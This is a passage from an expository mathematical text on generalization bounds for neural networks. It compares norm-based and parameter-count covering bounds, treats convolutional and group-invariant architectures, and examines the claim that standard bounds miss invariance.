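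To cover a whole network, we first cover the outputs of the first layer on the training inputs. We then take each centre as the input to the second layer, cover the resulting outputs, and continue to the last layer. The numbers of centres multiply across layers, so the entropies add.

An error in layer $i$ can grow on its way to the output by at most the product of the later spectral norms, because ReLU does not enlarge it. Let $s_i$ be the limit on the spectral norm of layer $i$ and $b_i$ the limit on its (2,1) norm. If layer $i$ may use a share $\alpha_i$ of the total error ε, its own cover needs radius $\alpha_i\varepsilon/\prod_{j>i}s_j$. The signals that reach it have root-mean-square length at most $R\prod_{j<i}s_j$. Putting both into the one-layer bound, and leaving out the rounding, gives an entropy for layer $i$ of

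$$\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\prod_j s_j^2\Big)\frac{(b_i/s_i)^2}{\alpha_i^2}\log(2W^2),$$

where $W$ is again the size of the largest layer. The shares must add up to 1, and the total is smallest when $\alpha_i$ is proportional to $(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}$. The result is

$$\log N(\varepsilon)\le\frac{A^2\log(2W^2)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad A=R\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L s_i\Big)\left(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

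In the theorem, $b_i$ can also measure the distance of the weights from a fixed reference matrix, such as the initial weights. Subtracting a fixed matrix shifts the centres of a cover without changing their number.

### Margins

A classifier with several classes produces one number per class, and its margin on an example is the correct class's number minus the largest of the others. The proof uses a loss that falls in a straight line from 1 at margin zero to 0 at margin γ. Dudley's integral then shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

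$$P(\text{error})\le\widehat R_\gamma+\tilde O\left(\frac{A\log W}{\gamma\sqrt m}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}}\right).$$

Here $\widehat R_\gamma$ is the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ, and $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. $A$ can be computed from the trained network's own norms because a union bound over a grid of possible norm limits extends the result to all of them.

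Doubling the last weight matrix doubles every margin without changing any prediction. If the reference matrix is zero, it also doubles $A$, so $A/\gamma$ stays the same when $\gamma$ doubles too. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) stresses that a margin bound is not valid without this normalisation.

Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, found that the proof mistakenly omits the rounding-up in the one-layer bound. Their corrected version also has a constant one third larger, but the growth rates are the same.

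Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky also prove a lower bound proportional to the product of the spectral norms, so any upper bound for this class must depend on that product. The sum over layers has no matching lower bound.

$W$ appears explicitly only in a logarithm, but $b_i$ can also grow with width. If the reference matrix is zero and all $L$ layers are orthogonal $W$-by-$W$ matrices, each ratio $b_i/s_i$ is $W$ and $A^2$ is $R^2L^3W^2$. For inputs of length 1, $A^2$ is $L^2$ times the number of weights. Using the initial weights as the reference helps if training leaves most of them nearly unchanged. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) also note this in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* and add that the gain is largest when training updates few weights.

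$A$ does not depend on whether a network is invariant. For example, reversing the sign of the weights into one neuron preserves every norm but can destroy an invariance. Weight sharing can change $A$. Some versions of the theorem, such as the one in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019), use the norms of a convolutional network's filters instead of those of its full matrices. In group convolutions, the norms may also depend on the size of the group.

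### Where the two bounds cross

Graf and colleagues derive a norm bound and a parameter-count bound from the same list of averages, which makes the two easy to compare. Each average consists of $k$ draws from $2S$ vectors. One can count the possible sequences of draws, of which there are $(2S)^k$. One can also record how many times each vector occurs, a number between 0 and $k$, which gives at most $(k+1)^{2S}$ averages. Their proof is for convolutional layers, but for a layer without weight sharing the same counting gives

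$$\log N(\varepsilon)\le\min\{\,k\log(2S),\ 2S\log(k+1)\,\},\qquad k=\left\lceil\frac{R^2b^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil.$$

At $k=2S$ the two expressions are almost equal, so they cross at

$$\varepsilon^*\approx\frac{Rb}{\sqrt{2S}}.$$

The norm bound is smaller than the parameter-count bound only when $\varepsilon > \varepsilon^*$. For the layer with 10,000 weights, $R=1$ and $b=10$, the two bounds cross at $\varepsilon^* = 0.071$.

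| Accuracy ε | Norm bound | Parameter-count bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,961 | 120,000 |
| 0.071 | 198,000 | 198,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 million | 276,000 |

Halving ε roughly quadruples the norm bound. It adds at most about $2S\log 4$ to the parameter-count bound.

The same comparison applies to the five-layer network of the last section, with its biases set to zero. Suppose its inputs have root-mean-square length 1, every spectral norm is at most 1, and the (2,1) norms are at most 10 in the first four layers. The last layer has a single neuron, so its (2,1) norm equals its spectral norm. The norm bound is then about $74{,}000/\varepsilon^2$, and it crosses the grid bound near ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.01, the norm bound is 742 million and the grid bound is 961,000.

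Dudley's integral avoids much of the increase in required examples that comes with small ε. For the kind of loss used in the earlier sections, the norm bound still requires about 230 billion examples for a gap of 0.1, compared with 75 million from the grid. With (2,1) norms of at most 1 in every layer, it would still require about 4 billion. If the norms stay fixed as the network widens, the norm requirement grows only logarithmically, so it must eventually fall below the grid's, but at 100 neurons per layer it is still far larger.

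### True and random labels

The 2017 theorem attracted attention partly because of a puzzle about random labels. Experiments had shown that standard networks can fit a training set with random labels. A network class that can do this can produce any labelling of the sample, so a complexity measure that only counts labellings has the same value for it as for the class of all functions. That value is also the same whether the labels are true or random.

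Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained a version of AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used plain stochastic gradient descent without regularisation, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of the spectral norms closely followed the difference between test and training error. The product kept growing after that difference levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed the growth.

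The raw margins looked much the same for true and random labels, but after division by the norms in the theorem, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. The normalised margins also ranked data sets plausibly. They were much larger for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that many methods classify with about 1% error, than for CIFAR-10. The margins for CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, resembled those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made no visible difference.

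These results are evidence that the norms track the difficulty of a task. But the experiments compared margin distributions and did not test whether the bound falls below 1. A bound of 1 or more guarantees nothing about an error rate.

### Values on trained networks

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022), in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*, compared five covering bounds for sigmoid networks trained on MNIST, starting from an architecture with three hidden layers of 250 neurons. For each bound, they estimated how many examples are required to guarantee an error below 1, given the trained network's training loss. The norm-based bounds required more examples than the bounds based on network size, even for networks with about three billion parameters. An older norm bound, in which the entropy grows as $\varepsilon^{-2L}$, gave numbers so large that they left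 it off the graph. They attribute the norm-based bounds' worse results to the products of norms and the polynomial dependence on $1/\varepsilon$.

The best of the five was their own bound for networks with Gaussian noise added after each layer, which depends on the number of weights and not on their norms. It beat the others even when the noise had a standard deviation of only $10^{-240}$. Noise this small has no practical effect on the predictions, so the improvement comes entirely from the method of proof.

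Graf and colleagues evaluated a dozen bounds on two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 6 and 11 layers and test accuracies of 72.5% and 77.9%. All the bounds exceeded 1, and the smallest were those that depend mainly on the number of parameters. They also trained ResNet18, a larger network with connections that skip layers, and computed both of their own bounds on its Rademacher complexity. On CIFAR-10 the norm bound was $1.0\times10^{10}$ and the parameter-count bound was 880. The parameter-count bound falls as $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, so reducing it to 1 would take nearly 800,000 times as much data.

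They then trained the network again under limits on each layer's Lipschitz constant and its distance from the initial weights:

| Data set | Norm bound, without limits → with limits | Parameter-count bound | Gap between test and training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $1.0\times10^{10}$ → $1.8\times10^{8}$ | 880 → 780 | 0.24 → 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | $1.7\times10^{11}$ → $2.6\times10^{8}$ | 930 → 790 | 0.54 → 0.16 |
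| Tiny ImageNet | $4.5\times10^{13}$ → $8.9\times10^{8}$ | 1,100 → 890 | 0.62 → 0.21 |

Test error did not rise on any of the three, so a large part of the product of norms in ordinary training is avoidable. Graf and colleagues conclude that the norm bound is the better guide to generalisation, although the parameter-count bound is tighter. This is a fair argument for using norms to compare networks, but it gives no guarantee about their error. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of $1.8\times10^8$ is as uninformative as one of $10^{10}$.

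### Bounds with no dependence on size

Bounds that use other norms can avoid even a logarithmic dependence on width. Ledent and colleagues cite one of order $R\sqrt{L/m}$ times the product of the Frobenius norms, where a matrix's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If each matrix has $r$ singular values equal to 1 and the rest zero, that product is $r^{L/2}$ and the number of examples needed grows as $r^L$. For five layers of rank 10, $r^L$ is 100,000, while the product of the spectral norms is 1.

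The guarantee from a norm bound alone also depends on the function applied after the matrix. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir, 2023) studies functions $f(Mx)$, where $f$ is a fixed Lipschitz function and the matrix $M$ has Frobenius norm at most $B$. If $M$ is a single row, about $B^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough for error $\varepsilon$. For a general matrix, the number is still independent of the dimensions of $M$, but it is exponential in $B^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A lower bound of the same form shows that the exponential dependence is unavoidable.

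If $B$ instead limits the distance from a non-zero reference matrix, no size-independent bound exists, even when the reference matrix has a very small spectral norm. This is because $f$ can mix the neurons arbitrarily. For ordinary networks with one hidden layer, where a smooth activation acts on each neuron separately, Magen and Shamir prove a size-independent bound that is polynomial in the norms.

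### Low-rank bounds

Trained weight matrices tend to be close to low rank, especially in deep networks, and a low-rank matrix has fewer degrees of freedom than entries. Ledent and colleagues used this to derive bounds that interpolate between a parameter count and a norm bound. They measure each layer by a Schatten quantity, the sum of the $p$-th powers of the weight matrix's singular values. This sum approaches the rank as $p$ approaches 0, and equals the squared Frobenius norm at $p=2$.

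For a layer with index $p$, the bound contains the product of all the spectral norms raised to the power $2p/(p+2)$. At $p=0$ this product disappears. Each layer then contributes its rank times the sum of its input and output widths, and the number of examples needed is of order $WrL^2$ for layers of width $W$ and rank $r$. For example, a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 contributes $5\times200=1{,}000$ instead of its 10,000 entries. At $p=2$ the product has power 1 and the bound behaves more like a norm bound, though it still depends somewhat on width. The bound holds for all choices of $p$ at once, so $p$ can be chosen separately for each layer after training.

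This describes trained networks more accurately, and it gives networks with large norms but low rank a bound that avoids the product of norms. At the parameter-count end of the range, the bound still exceeds 1 unless there are more than $WrL^2$ examples.

### The objection to uniform convergence

All these results bound the largest gap over a class, an approach known as uniform convergence. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue that better norms may never be enough to explain generalization. They construct linear classifiers and neural networks, trained by gradient descent, for which they prove that the approach fails. Even for the smallest possible class, which contains only the classifiers that gradient descent produces, all with test error below a small $\varepsilon$, the best uniform convergence bound is larger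 than $1-\varepsilon$.

A gap that large means that for a typical training set, some member of the class gets nearly all of the examples in that set wrong, even though every member has a small test error. That member was produced from different data, and gradient descent would not have chosen it for this training set, but the bound still has to hold for it.

One reply to the objection cites a classical theorem that a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that this does not answer the objection, because learnability requires success on every distribution, while the objection concerns a particular algorithm on a particular distribution. Magen and Shamir add an example outside neural networks, a convex linear prediction problem that stochastic gradient descent can learn even though uniform convergence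 fails.

A better reply is that the examples are constructed. They prove that uniform convergence can fail for overparameterised networks but leave open whether it fails for a given network on real images. Nagarajan and Kolter conclude only that such bounds may not give a complete picture. The examples do rule out a general argument that a well-chosen norm must always explain why a trained network generalises.

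### Bounds below 1

In their 2025 survey of earlier work, Ledent and colleagues describe norm bounds as largely vacuous "by large margins". One improvement replaces worst-case products of norms with the sizes of signals measured on the training data, which are usually much smaller.

Most bounds that fall below 1 for practical networks use more than the architecture and its norms. Some are derived by compressing the trained network or rounding its weights, then counting the possible descriptions. Others come from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a network with randomly drawn weights in terms of how far their distribution lies from a reference distribution. Using part of the data to choose the reference distribution makes the bound much smaller. Ledent and colleagues also cite a PAC-Bayes bound in Frobenius norms that has no extra factor of width and falls below 1 in various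 cases, but it covers only two-layer networks with particular smooth activations.

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani object that many of these methods work in two steps and don't explain the first. The simplest version is to train on most of the data and test on the rest, which gives a tight guarantee without any theory of the network. A compression bound likewise does not explain why training found a compressible network. Wang and colleagues' theorem, described above, explains some of that compressibility, though not for ReLU networks.

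## Convolutional networks with shared weights

A parameter-count bound is tighter when an architecture has fewer free weights. Convolutional networks, a standard architecture for images, have fewer because they apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image.

### One filter at every position

A convolutional layer can apply a 3-by-3 filter, which has nine weights, to a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the MNIST digits. The layer places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds the nine products to get one output. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats this, counting pixels beyond the edge as zero, until it has one output for each of the 784 positions. A fully connected layer from 784 inputs to 784 outputs has 614,656 weights.

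The convolution can also be written as a matrix of that size, but at most 6,724 of its entries are non-zero, and these take only nine different values. If the image moves one pixel to the right, so do the outputs, except at the edges, so the layer is equivariant under shifts. A network that sums the outputs of such layers over all positions is invariant.

The grid cover from the section on bounded weights carries over with almost no change. If we round the nine weights, every copy of a weight moves by the same amount, so no entry of the full matrix moves by more than the grid spacing. The perturbation argument applies to the full matrix as before, but the cover has to list only the possible values of nine weights. For pixels between 0 and 1, weights between −1 and 1, and an accuracy of 0.01 at every output, the counts for a single layer are:

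| Layer | Free weights | Bits per weight | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 614,656 | 18 | 11.1 million |
| 3-by-3 patches, separate weights at each position | 6,724 | 11 | 74,000 |
| 3-by-3 patches, shared weights | 9 | 11 | 99 |

The bits per weight fall from 18 to 11 because each output adds up nine rounding errors instead of 784. Restricting the connections to small patches divides the total by 150, even though the layer with separate weights at each position is not equivariant. Sharing the weights further divides the total by about 750.

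### Distance from the initial weights

The grid cover allows for the worst possible growth of errors from layer to layer. *Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Long and Sedghi, 2019) replaces this worst case with the distance the weights move in training. In the paper's basic setting, every input has Euclidean length at most 1, and each layer's full matrix has spectral norm 1 before training. The distance β is the sum, over all layers, of the spectral norm of the change in the full matrix.

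If layer $i$ has moved by $\beta_i$, it stretches a signal by a factor of at most $1+\beta_i$. The product of these factors over all layers is at most $e^\beta$. For a loss with Lipschitz constant λ, changing one layer's matrix by an amount with spectral norm η therefore changes the loss by at most $\lambda e^\beta\eta$. Replacing the layers one at a time extends this bound to a change in all of them.

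It remains to cover the permitted weights, which form a ball of radius β in $S$ dimensions. At any radius ρ up to β, at most $(3\beta/\rho)^S$ centres are enough, much as in Cucker and Smale's bound for balls. With $\rho=\varepsilon/(\lambda e^\beta)$ this gives

$$N(\varepsilon)\le\left(\frac{3\beta\lambda e^\beta}{\varepsilon}\right)^S,\qquad \log N(\varepsilon)\le S\left(\beta+\log\frac{3\beta\lambda}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

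The size of the cover has the form $(B/\varepsilon)^S$, where $B$ depends on the distance from initialisation and $S$ is the number of parameters, with each filter weight counted once. A distance of 10 adds about 14 bits per parameter, regardless of the network's depth.

For β of at least 5, Long and Sedghi bound the gap by a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(\beta+\log\lambda)+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

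Applying Dudley's integral in the standard way here would give a bound that contains $B$ itself instead of its logarithm, so the proof uses a different result from the theory of empirical processes. A companion bound multiplies the training loss by a factor slightly greater than 1, but its remaining term falls roughly as $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$, which is useful when the training loss is close to zero.

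The number of pixels does not appear in these formulas, partly because they assume inputs of length at most 1. An image of 784 pixels that all equal 1 has length 28. The more general theorem includes the maximum input length inside the logarithm, so a finer image can still slightly increase each parameter's contribution to the bound.

"Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks" compares its bound with the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky in a simple case. Each layer starts as the identity, and training adds $1/k^2$ to every entry of its $k$-by-$k$ filters. With $c$ channels (separate maps of values at each position) and images of $d$ by $d$ pixels, the older bound grows like $(c+1)^L$ with the depth $L$ and like $d^2$ with image size. The new bound grows linearly in $L$ and does not depend on $d$. Only the independence from $d$ has to do with convolution.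 The better dependence on depth comes from covering all the weights at once, and it also appears in a similar example with fully connected layers, where the older bound contains $2^L$ and the new one is again linear in $L$.

Long and Sedghi tested the bound by training a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying the number of channels, the initial learning rate and the batch size, with five random initialisations for each setting. The gap between training and test error increased with the product $S\beta$ but stayed almost flat as $S$ alone increased. They suggest this is because larger networks end up closer to their initial weights. The measured distances did eventually fall as $S$ grew, with fluctuations that they attribute partly to unstable training. The theorem does not specify its constant, so these experiments support the trend but do not show how large the bound is.

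### Filter norms

A norm-based bound for fully connected layers also holds for convolutional ones, but it counts each filter once for every position where it is applied. A single 3-by-3 filter of length 1 on the 28-by-28 image gives a full matrix with a (2,1) norm of nearly 784.

Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, cover each layer separately. Let a layer have $c$ filters with $q$ weights each, a Frobenius norm of at most $a$ for all the filters together, and $p$ positions. If $Z$ is the matrix of the layer's inputs over the whole sample, the entropy of its outputs is at most

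$$cq\,\log\left(1+\frac{2a\sqrt p\,\|Z\|_F}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

An error in a filter recurs at $p$ positions, which can multiply its Euclidean length by $\sqrt p$. In the example, this adds only $\log 28$, or about 3.3, per weight to the bound on the logarithm of the covering number. The norm is inside the logarithm and the number of weights is outside, so this is essentially a parameter-count bound for each layer. Its advantage shrinks when Lin and Zhang combine the layers, because they replace $\log(1+x)$ with the larger $\sqrt x$ to get a closed formula. Their final bound on the generalization gap grows as $p^{1/8}$ and as the fourth root of the product of spectral norms.

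*Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* proves a bound in which the norms appear outside the logarithm. The proof treats every patch of every image as a separate example and applies the same linear function to each, so a sample of 10,000 images becomes 7.84 million patches. This increase has little effect on the bound, because a 2002 theorem of Zhang covers linear functions at all the points of a data set, with the number of points only inside a logarithm. If the filters lie within Frobenius distance $a$ of their initial values and no patch is longer than $b$, the entropy of one layer is of order $a^2b^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

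The bound now counts each filter once, but it still depends on the number of positions $w$, because the next layer combines the outputs from all of them. An error of $\varepsilon$ at each position can add up to a Euclidean length of $\sqrt w\,\varepsilon$, so the bound multiplies the layer's norm by $\sqrt w$. For the filter of length 1, this reduces the factor from about 784 to 28. Max pooling over 2 by 2 blocks keeps only the largest output in each block, which leaves 196 positions and reduces the factor to 14. The bound also still contains the spectral norms of the full matrices, outside the logarithm.

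The same paper objects that the bound of Long and Sedghi stays at order $\sqrt{S/m}$ even when the weights have hardly moved from initialization. This is true for β of at least 5, but for smaller β their theorem has a term proportional to $\beta\lambda\sqrt{S/m}$, which goes to zero with β. A more basic difference is that Long and Sedghi's bound has the parameter count outside the logarithm and the spectral norms inside, while the other paper's bound has the norms outside and the parameter count inside. Neither proof can be adjusted to combine the advantages of both.

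In *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (2023), Galanti, Xu and colleagues prove a bound that avoids counting a filter at every position, even without weight sharing. It applies to networks in which each neuron has few inputs, and it uses the largest filter norm in each layer. When a filter is shared across $p$ positions, the Frobenius norm of the full matrix is $\sqrt p$ times that of the filter. Over five layers with 784 positions each, the product of the full-matrix norms is therefore $28^5$, or about 17 million, times the product of the filter norms. For layers of 3-by-3 patches, the new bound replaces each factor of 28 with 3, the square root of the number of positions that feed each neuron. The same guarantee holds for a network with a different filter at every position, which has no shift symmetry, if its filter norms are no larger.

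### Equal numbers of parameters, with and without invariance

These covers use small patches, the number of free weights and the size of the filters, but not equivariance itself. An arbitrary pattern of weight sharing could destroy the symmetry and leave the parameter count unchanged. Since these are upper bounds, however, they might not capture a further reduction from invariance. A lower bound for invariant networks with a given number of parameters can show whether such a reduction exists.

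Sepliarskaia, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) prove one for ReLU networks in *On the VC dimension of deep group convolutional neural networks*. A group-convolutional network replaces the shifts with any chosen group, for example rotations. Its input assigns one or more values to each group element, as an image assigns a brightness to each of 784 positions. The number of group elements is the resolution $r$. After the last layer, the network sums its outputs over all group elements, which makes it invariant.

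Let $\mathcal H$ be the class of all such networks with at most $S$ free parameters and $L$ layers, and $\mathcal F$ the class of ordinary fully connected networks within the same limits. For $L>3$ and $L<S^{0.99}$, there are universal constants $c$ and $C$ with

$$c\,\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)+S\log_2 r\big)\le\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)\le C\,\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)+LS\log_2 r\big).$$

The VC dimension of the ordinary networks is at least of order $SL\log(S/L)$ and at most of order $SL\log S$. The two sides of the theorem differ by at most a factor of order $L$. Sepliarskaia and colleagues note that $L$ is usually small in practice. For example, an early network of this kind for rotated digits had $L = 7$.

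The upper bound comes from counting the labellings that a network can give to $n$ fixed inputs as its weights vary. Within a region of weight space where no ReLU switches on or off, each neuron's value is a polynomial in the weights, of degree at most its layer number. By a known lemma, $M$ polynomials of degree $t$ in $v$ variables have at most $2(2eMt/v)^v$ sign patterns. In a layer with $u$ units, the lemma applies to $M=unr$ polynomials, because the network evaluates each unit at $r$ group elements for each of the $n$ inputs. The product of these counts over all layers bounds the number of labellings, which must be at least $2^n$ if the class can label the inputs in every way. After taking logarithms, $r$ contributes at most $S\log r$ per layer, which explains the term $LS\log_2r$.

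The lower bound has two parts. The term $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$ comes from group networks whose filters are supported on a single group element. Such a network applies one ordinary network at each element separately and adds the results. Given a set of vectors that ordinary networks can label in every way, we turn each vector into an input by placing it at one group element and filling the others with values from a distant range. A few extra neurons make the ordinary network output zero on that range, so the sum equals the ordinary network's output on the original vector. The group networks can therefore produce all the same labellings. The construction uses at most six times as many weights and one more layer.

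The other part uses the $r$ positions to store a list of labellings. With $r=8$, take three inputs, which have eight subsets. Assign each subset its own group element and its own number. An input takes that number at that element if it belongs to the subset, and a neutral value otherwise. A small ReLU network can compute a bump that is 1 near one chosen number and 0 at the other numbers and the neutral value, so the sum over the group is 1 exactly for the inputs in that number's subset. Moving the bump to another number selects another subset. One bump can thus produce every labelling of $\lfloor\log_2r\rfloor$ inputs with a fixed number of parameters, and adding bumps in separate ranges of values increases the number of inputs in proportion to $S$.

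So invariance lowers the VC dimension by at most a constant factor if $S$ stays the same. A convolutional network has a far smaller VC dimension than a typical fully connected network on the same image because its $S$ is smaller. The extra term in $r$ is consistent with the fact that removing functions from a class can never raise its VC dimension, because the invariant networks are not a subset of the ordinary ones with the same $S$. They would have many more weights if written out with full matrices.

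This is evidence that the objection of Sannai and colleagues does not apply to every kind of bound. For these networks, the parameter count, depth and resolution determine the worst-case VC dimension fairly closely, so the bound cannot be improved by a factor of $r$. It could still be improved by a factor of 2, because the theorem does not specify its constants. The theorem also allows weights of any size and specially constructed inputs, and it covers all architectures within the limits at once, so a particular architecture may have a smaller VC dimension.

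### From pseudodimension to covering numbers

To compare this theorem with the covers above, we need to turn a dimension into a covering number. Let the functions have values between 0 and 1 and pseudodimension $D$, and fix $m$ training inputs. If we round each function's values at these inputs down to multiples of ε, the answers to at most $m/\varepsilon$ yes/no questions determine the rounded values. Each question is whether the value at a certain input reaches a certain multiple of ε.

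By the definition of pseudodimension, no more than $D$ of these questions can receive every combination of answers. Sauer's lemma limits the number of different patterns that a class of VC dimension $D$ can produce on $M$ points to $(eM/D)^D$, for $M\ge D$. Functions with the same pattern differ by less than ε at every training input, so one of them can stand for all. With $M=m/\varepsilon$,

$$\log N(\varepsilon)\le D\log\frac{em}{\varepsilon D}.$$

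For $D=1{,}000$, $m=10{,}000$ and ε = 0.01, the entropy is at most about 7,900. Because the cover depends on the sample, it should be used with Rademacher complexity rather than the simple union bound.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues use a single threshold for all inputs, whereas the pseudodimension allows a different threshold for each input. Their lower bound also holds for the pseudodimension because a common threshold is a special case. Their upper bound holds because subtracting a different constant from each polynomial does not raise its degree. Clipping the outputs to lie between 0 and 1 cannot increase the pseudodimension. The entropy of the clipped group networks is therefore at most of order $SL\log(Sr)\log(m/\varepsilon)$, with no limit on the weights. The grid cover for bounded weights gives a bound of similar form. Summing the outputs over $r$ positions can multiply a rounding error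 by $r$, which adds $S\log r$ to the entropy.

An upper bound on the pseudodimension gives an upper bound on the covering number. But a large pseudodimension does not imply a large covering number at a given ε, because the functions may lie above or below their thresholds by much less than ε.

### Two parameters and an infinite group

Petersen and Sepliarskaia (2022) give an extreme example in *VC dimensions of group convolutional neural networks*. Their networks have one convolutional layer with a fixed filter $K$ and only two free parameters, $c_1$ and $c_2$. Each network convolves the input with $K$, adds $c_1$, applies ReLU, integrates over the group, adds $c_2$ and outputs the sign of the result. The output is invariant under the whole group.

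For a finite group with $|G|\ge16$, the VC dimension is at most $\log_2|G|+9\log_2\log_2|G|$. To see why it is finite, consider $n$ inputs. The integral for each input is a piecewise linear function of $c_1$ with at most $|G|$ breaks, so the breaks for all the inputs divide the line into at most $n|G|+1$ intervals. Within each interval, the $n$ functions are straight lines that cross at most $n(n-1)/2$ times, and $c_2$ only sets the height above which an input gets the label +1. The number of labellings is therefore at most $(n|G|+1)\,n(n+1)/2$. For every labelling to be possible, this bound must be at least $2^n$, so $n$ cannot be much larger than $\log_2|G|$.

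A suitable filter nearly attains this limit. Petersen and Sepliarskaia design it so that the ranking of the $n$ inputs changes as $c_1$ varies, with every subset at the top for some value of $c_1$. For ten inputs, the construction needs 5,040 group elements if the group contains a transformation that is its own inverse, such as a half-turn. An infinite compact group always has enough elements, so for every $n$ some filter gives a VC dimension of at least $n$.

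The paper describes this as infinite VC dimension for two-parameter families. The theorem allows the filter to depend on $n$, so it rules out a finite bound that holds for all filters. This is possible because the filter need only be bounded, so it can vary as sharply as the construction requires. The parameter count does not include the filter because it is fixed before training. A larger group gives such a filter more room to vary, so more invariance can go together with a higher VC dimension.

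Taking the sign also matters because it discards the size of the output. Suppose $c_1$ and $c_2$ lie between −1 and 1 and the integral is an average over the group. Changing $c_1$ and $c_2$ by at most ε/2 each then changes the output before the sign is taken by at most ε, for every input and every filter. At ε = 0.01, a 200 by 200 grid of values is enough, so the entropy is at most 10.6 even for an infinite group.

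The two results are compatible because the labellings depend on tiny differences in output. If such a family labels 40 inputs in every possible way and every output is at least γ from zero, any cover with radius below γ must have a separate centre for each of the $2^{40}$ labellings. A grid covers the family with only about $(2/\gamma)^2$ centres, so γ can be at most about two millionths. The family therefore cannot produce all these labellings with a margin of 0.01, and the bound for a loss that requires that margin can use the small cover.

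## Order-invariant networks and the argument that standard bounds miss invariance

Some data have no natural order. A laser scanner records an object as a set of points in space, and listing the points in a different order does not change the object. A network that classifies such objects should give the same output for all $n!$ orders of its $n$ input points. Sannai and colleagues had such networks in mind when they objected to the standard bounds.

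### Deep Sets

The best-known architecture for sets comes from Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*. It applies the same network φ to every point, adds up the results and passes the sum to a second network ρ:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\rho\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi(x_i)\Big).$$

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so $f$ does not depend on the order of the points. Conversely, every order-invariant function has this form if the points come from a countable set. For real-valued points, Zaheer and colleagues prove the converse for sets of a fixed size.

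The points can also interact before the sum, in layers that are equivariant under reordering. For $n$ numbers, an ordinary layer multiplies the inputs by an $n$-by-$n$ weight matrix and then applies the activation function. The layer is equivariant exactly when the matrix is

$$\lambda I+\gamma\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}$ has a 1 in every position. Before the activation, output $i$ is $\lambda x_i$ plus γ times the sum of all the inputs. With λ = 1 and γ = 2, the inputs (1, 0, 4) give (11, 10, 14), and swapping the first two inputs swaps the first two outputs. No other matrix works, because reordering the rows and columns together must leave the matrix unchanged. Some reordering takes any diagonal position to any other, so all the diagonal entries must be equal, and the same goes for the entries off the diagonal.

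The layer therefore has 2 free weights instead of $n^2$, which is 10,000 for $n=100$. If each point has several coordinates, λ and γ become matrices whose size does not depend on $n$. Zaheer and colleagues trained a network with three such layers on 9,843 objects from 40 classes. It classified 90% of the test objects correctly with 5,000 points per object, and 82% with 100.

### The argument

Sannai and colleagues argue that the known bounds on the entropy of network classes cannot be tight for invariant networks, because these bounds depend on the number of parameters or on their norms, and neither determines whether a network is invariant. They propose a bound based on the volume of the quotient space instead.

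The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. A formula that omits symmetry can still give the right size for a class if symmetry does not affect the size, or affects it only through a quantity the formula contains, such as the number of free weights.

The standard bounds behave differently depending on how the class of invariant networks is defined. Sannai and colleagues formally define an invariant network as any member of an ordinary class of fully connected ReLU networks whose function happens to be invariant. Their leading example, however, is Deep Sets, whose architecture guarantees invariance by sharing weights.

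### Invariant members of a larger class

The invariant networks are by definition a subset of the larger class, so any cover of the larger class also covers them. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states more precisely that a subset never has a larger covering number than the full set if the cover's centres may lie outside the subset.

The larger class's bound therefore applies unchanged. For example, the 1.4 million bits that cover the five-layer network from the section on bounded weights also cover the subset of its functions whose output does not depend on the order of the ten inputs. The bound does not include the number of orders, $10!$.

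This can greatly overestimate the entropy of the invariant functions, as a linear example shows. For $w\cdot x$ with ten inputs between 0 and 1 and ten weights between −1 and 1, knowing each weight to within 0.001 determines the output to within 0.01. That requires 1,000 values per weight, so the entropy is at most $10\log 1000$, or 69.1. A linear function is order-invariant only if its ten weights are equal, so the invariant functions have one free weight and an entropy of $\log 1000$, or 6.9. The bound for the larger class is therefore ten times too large for them.

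Sannai and colleagues are right about this case, but a parameter count still gives the correct value when it counts only the one weight that invariance leaves free. The group has order 3,628,800, while the entropy falls by a factor of 10, so the order would have been a poor guide to the reduction in entropy.

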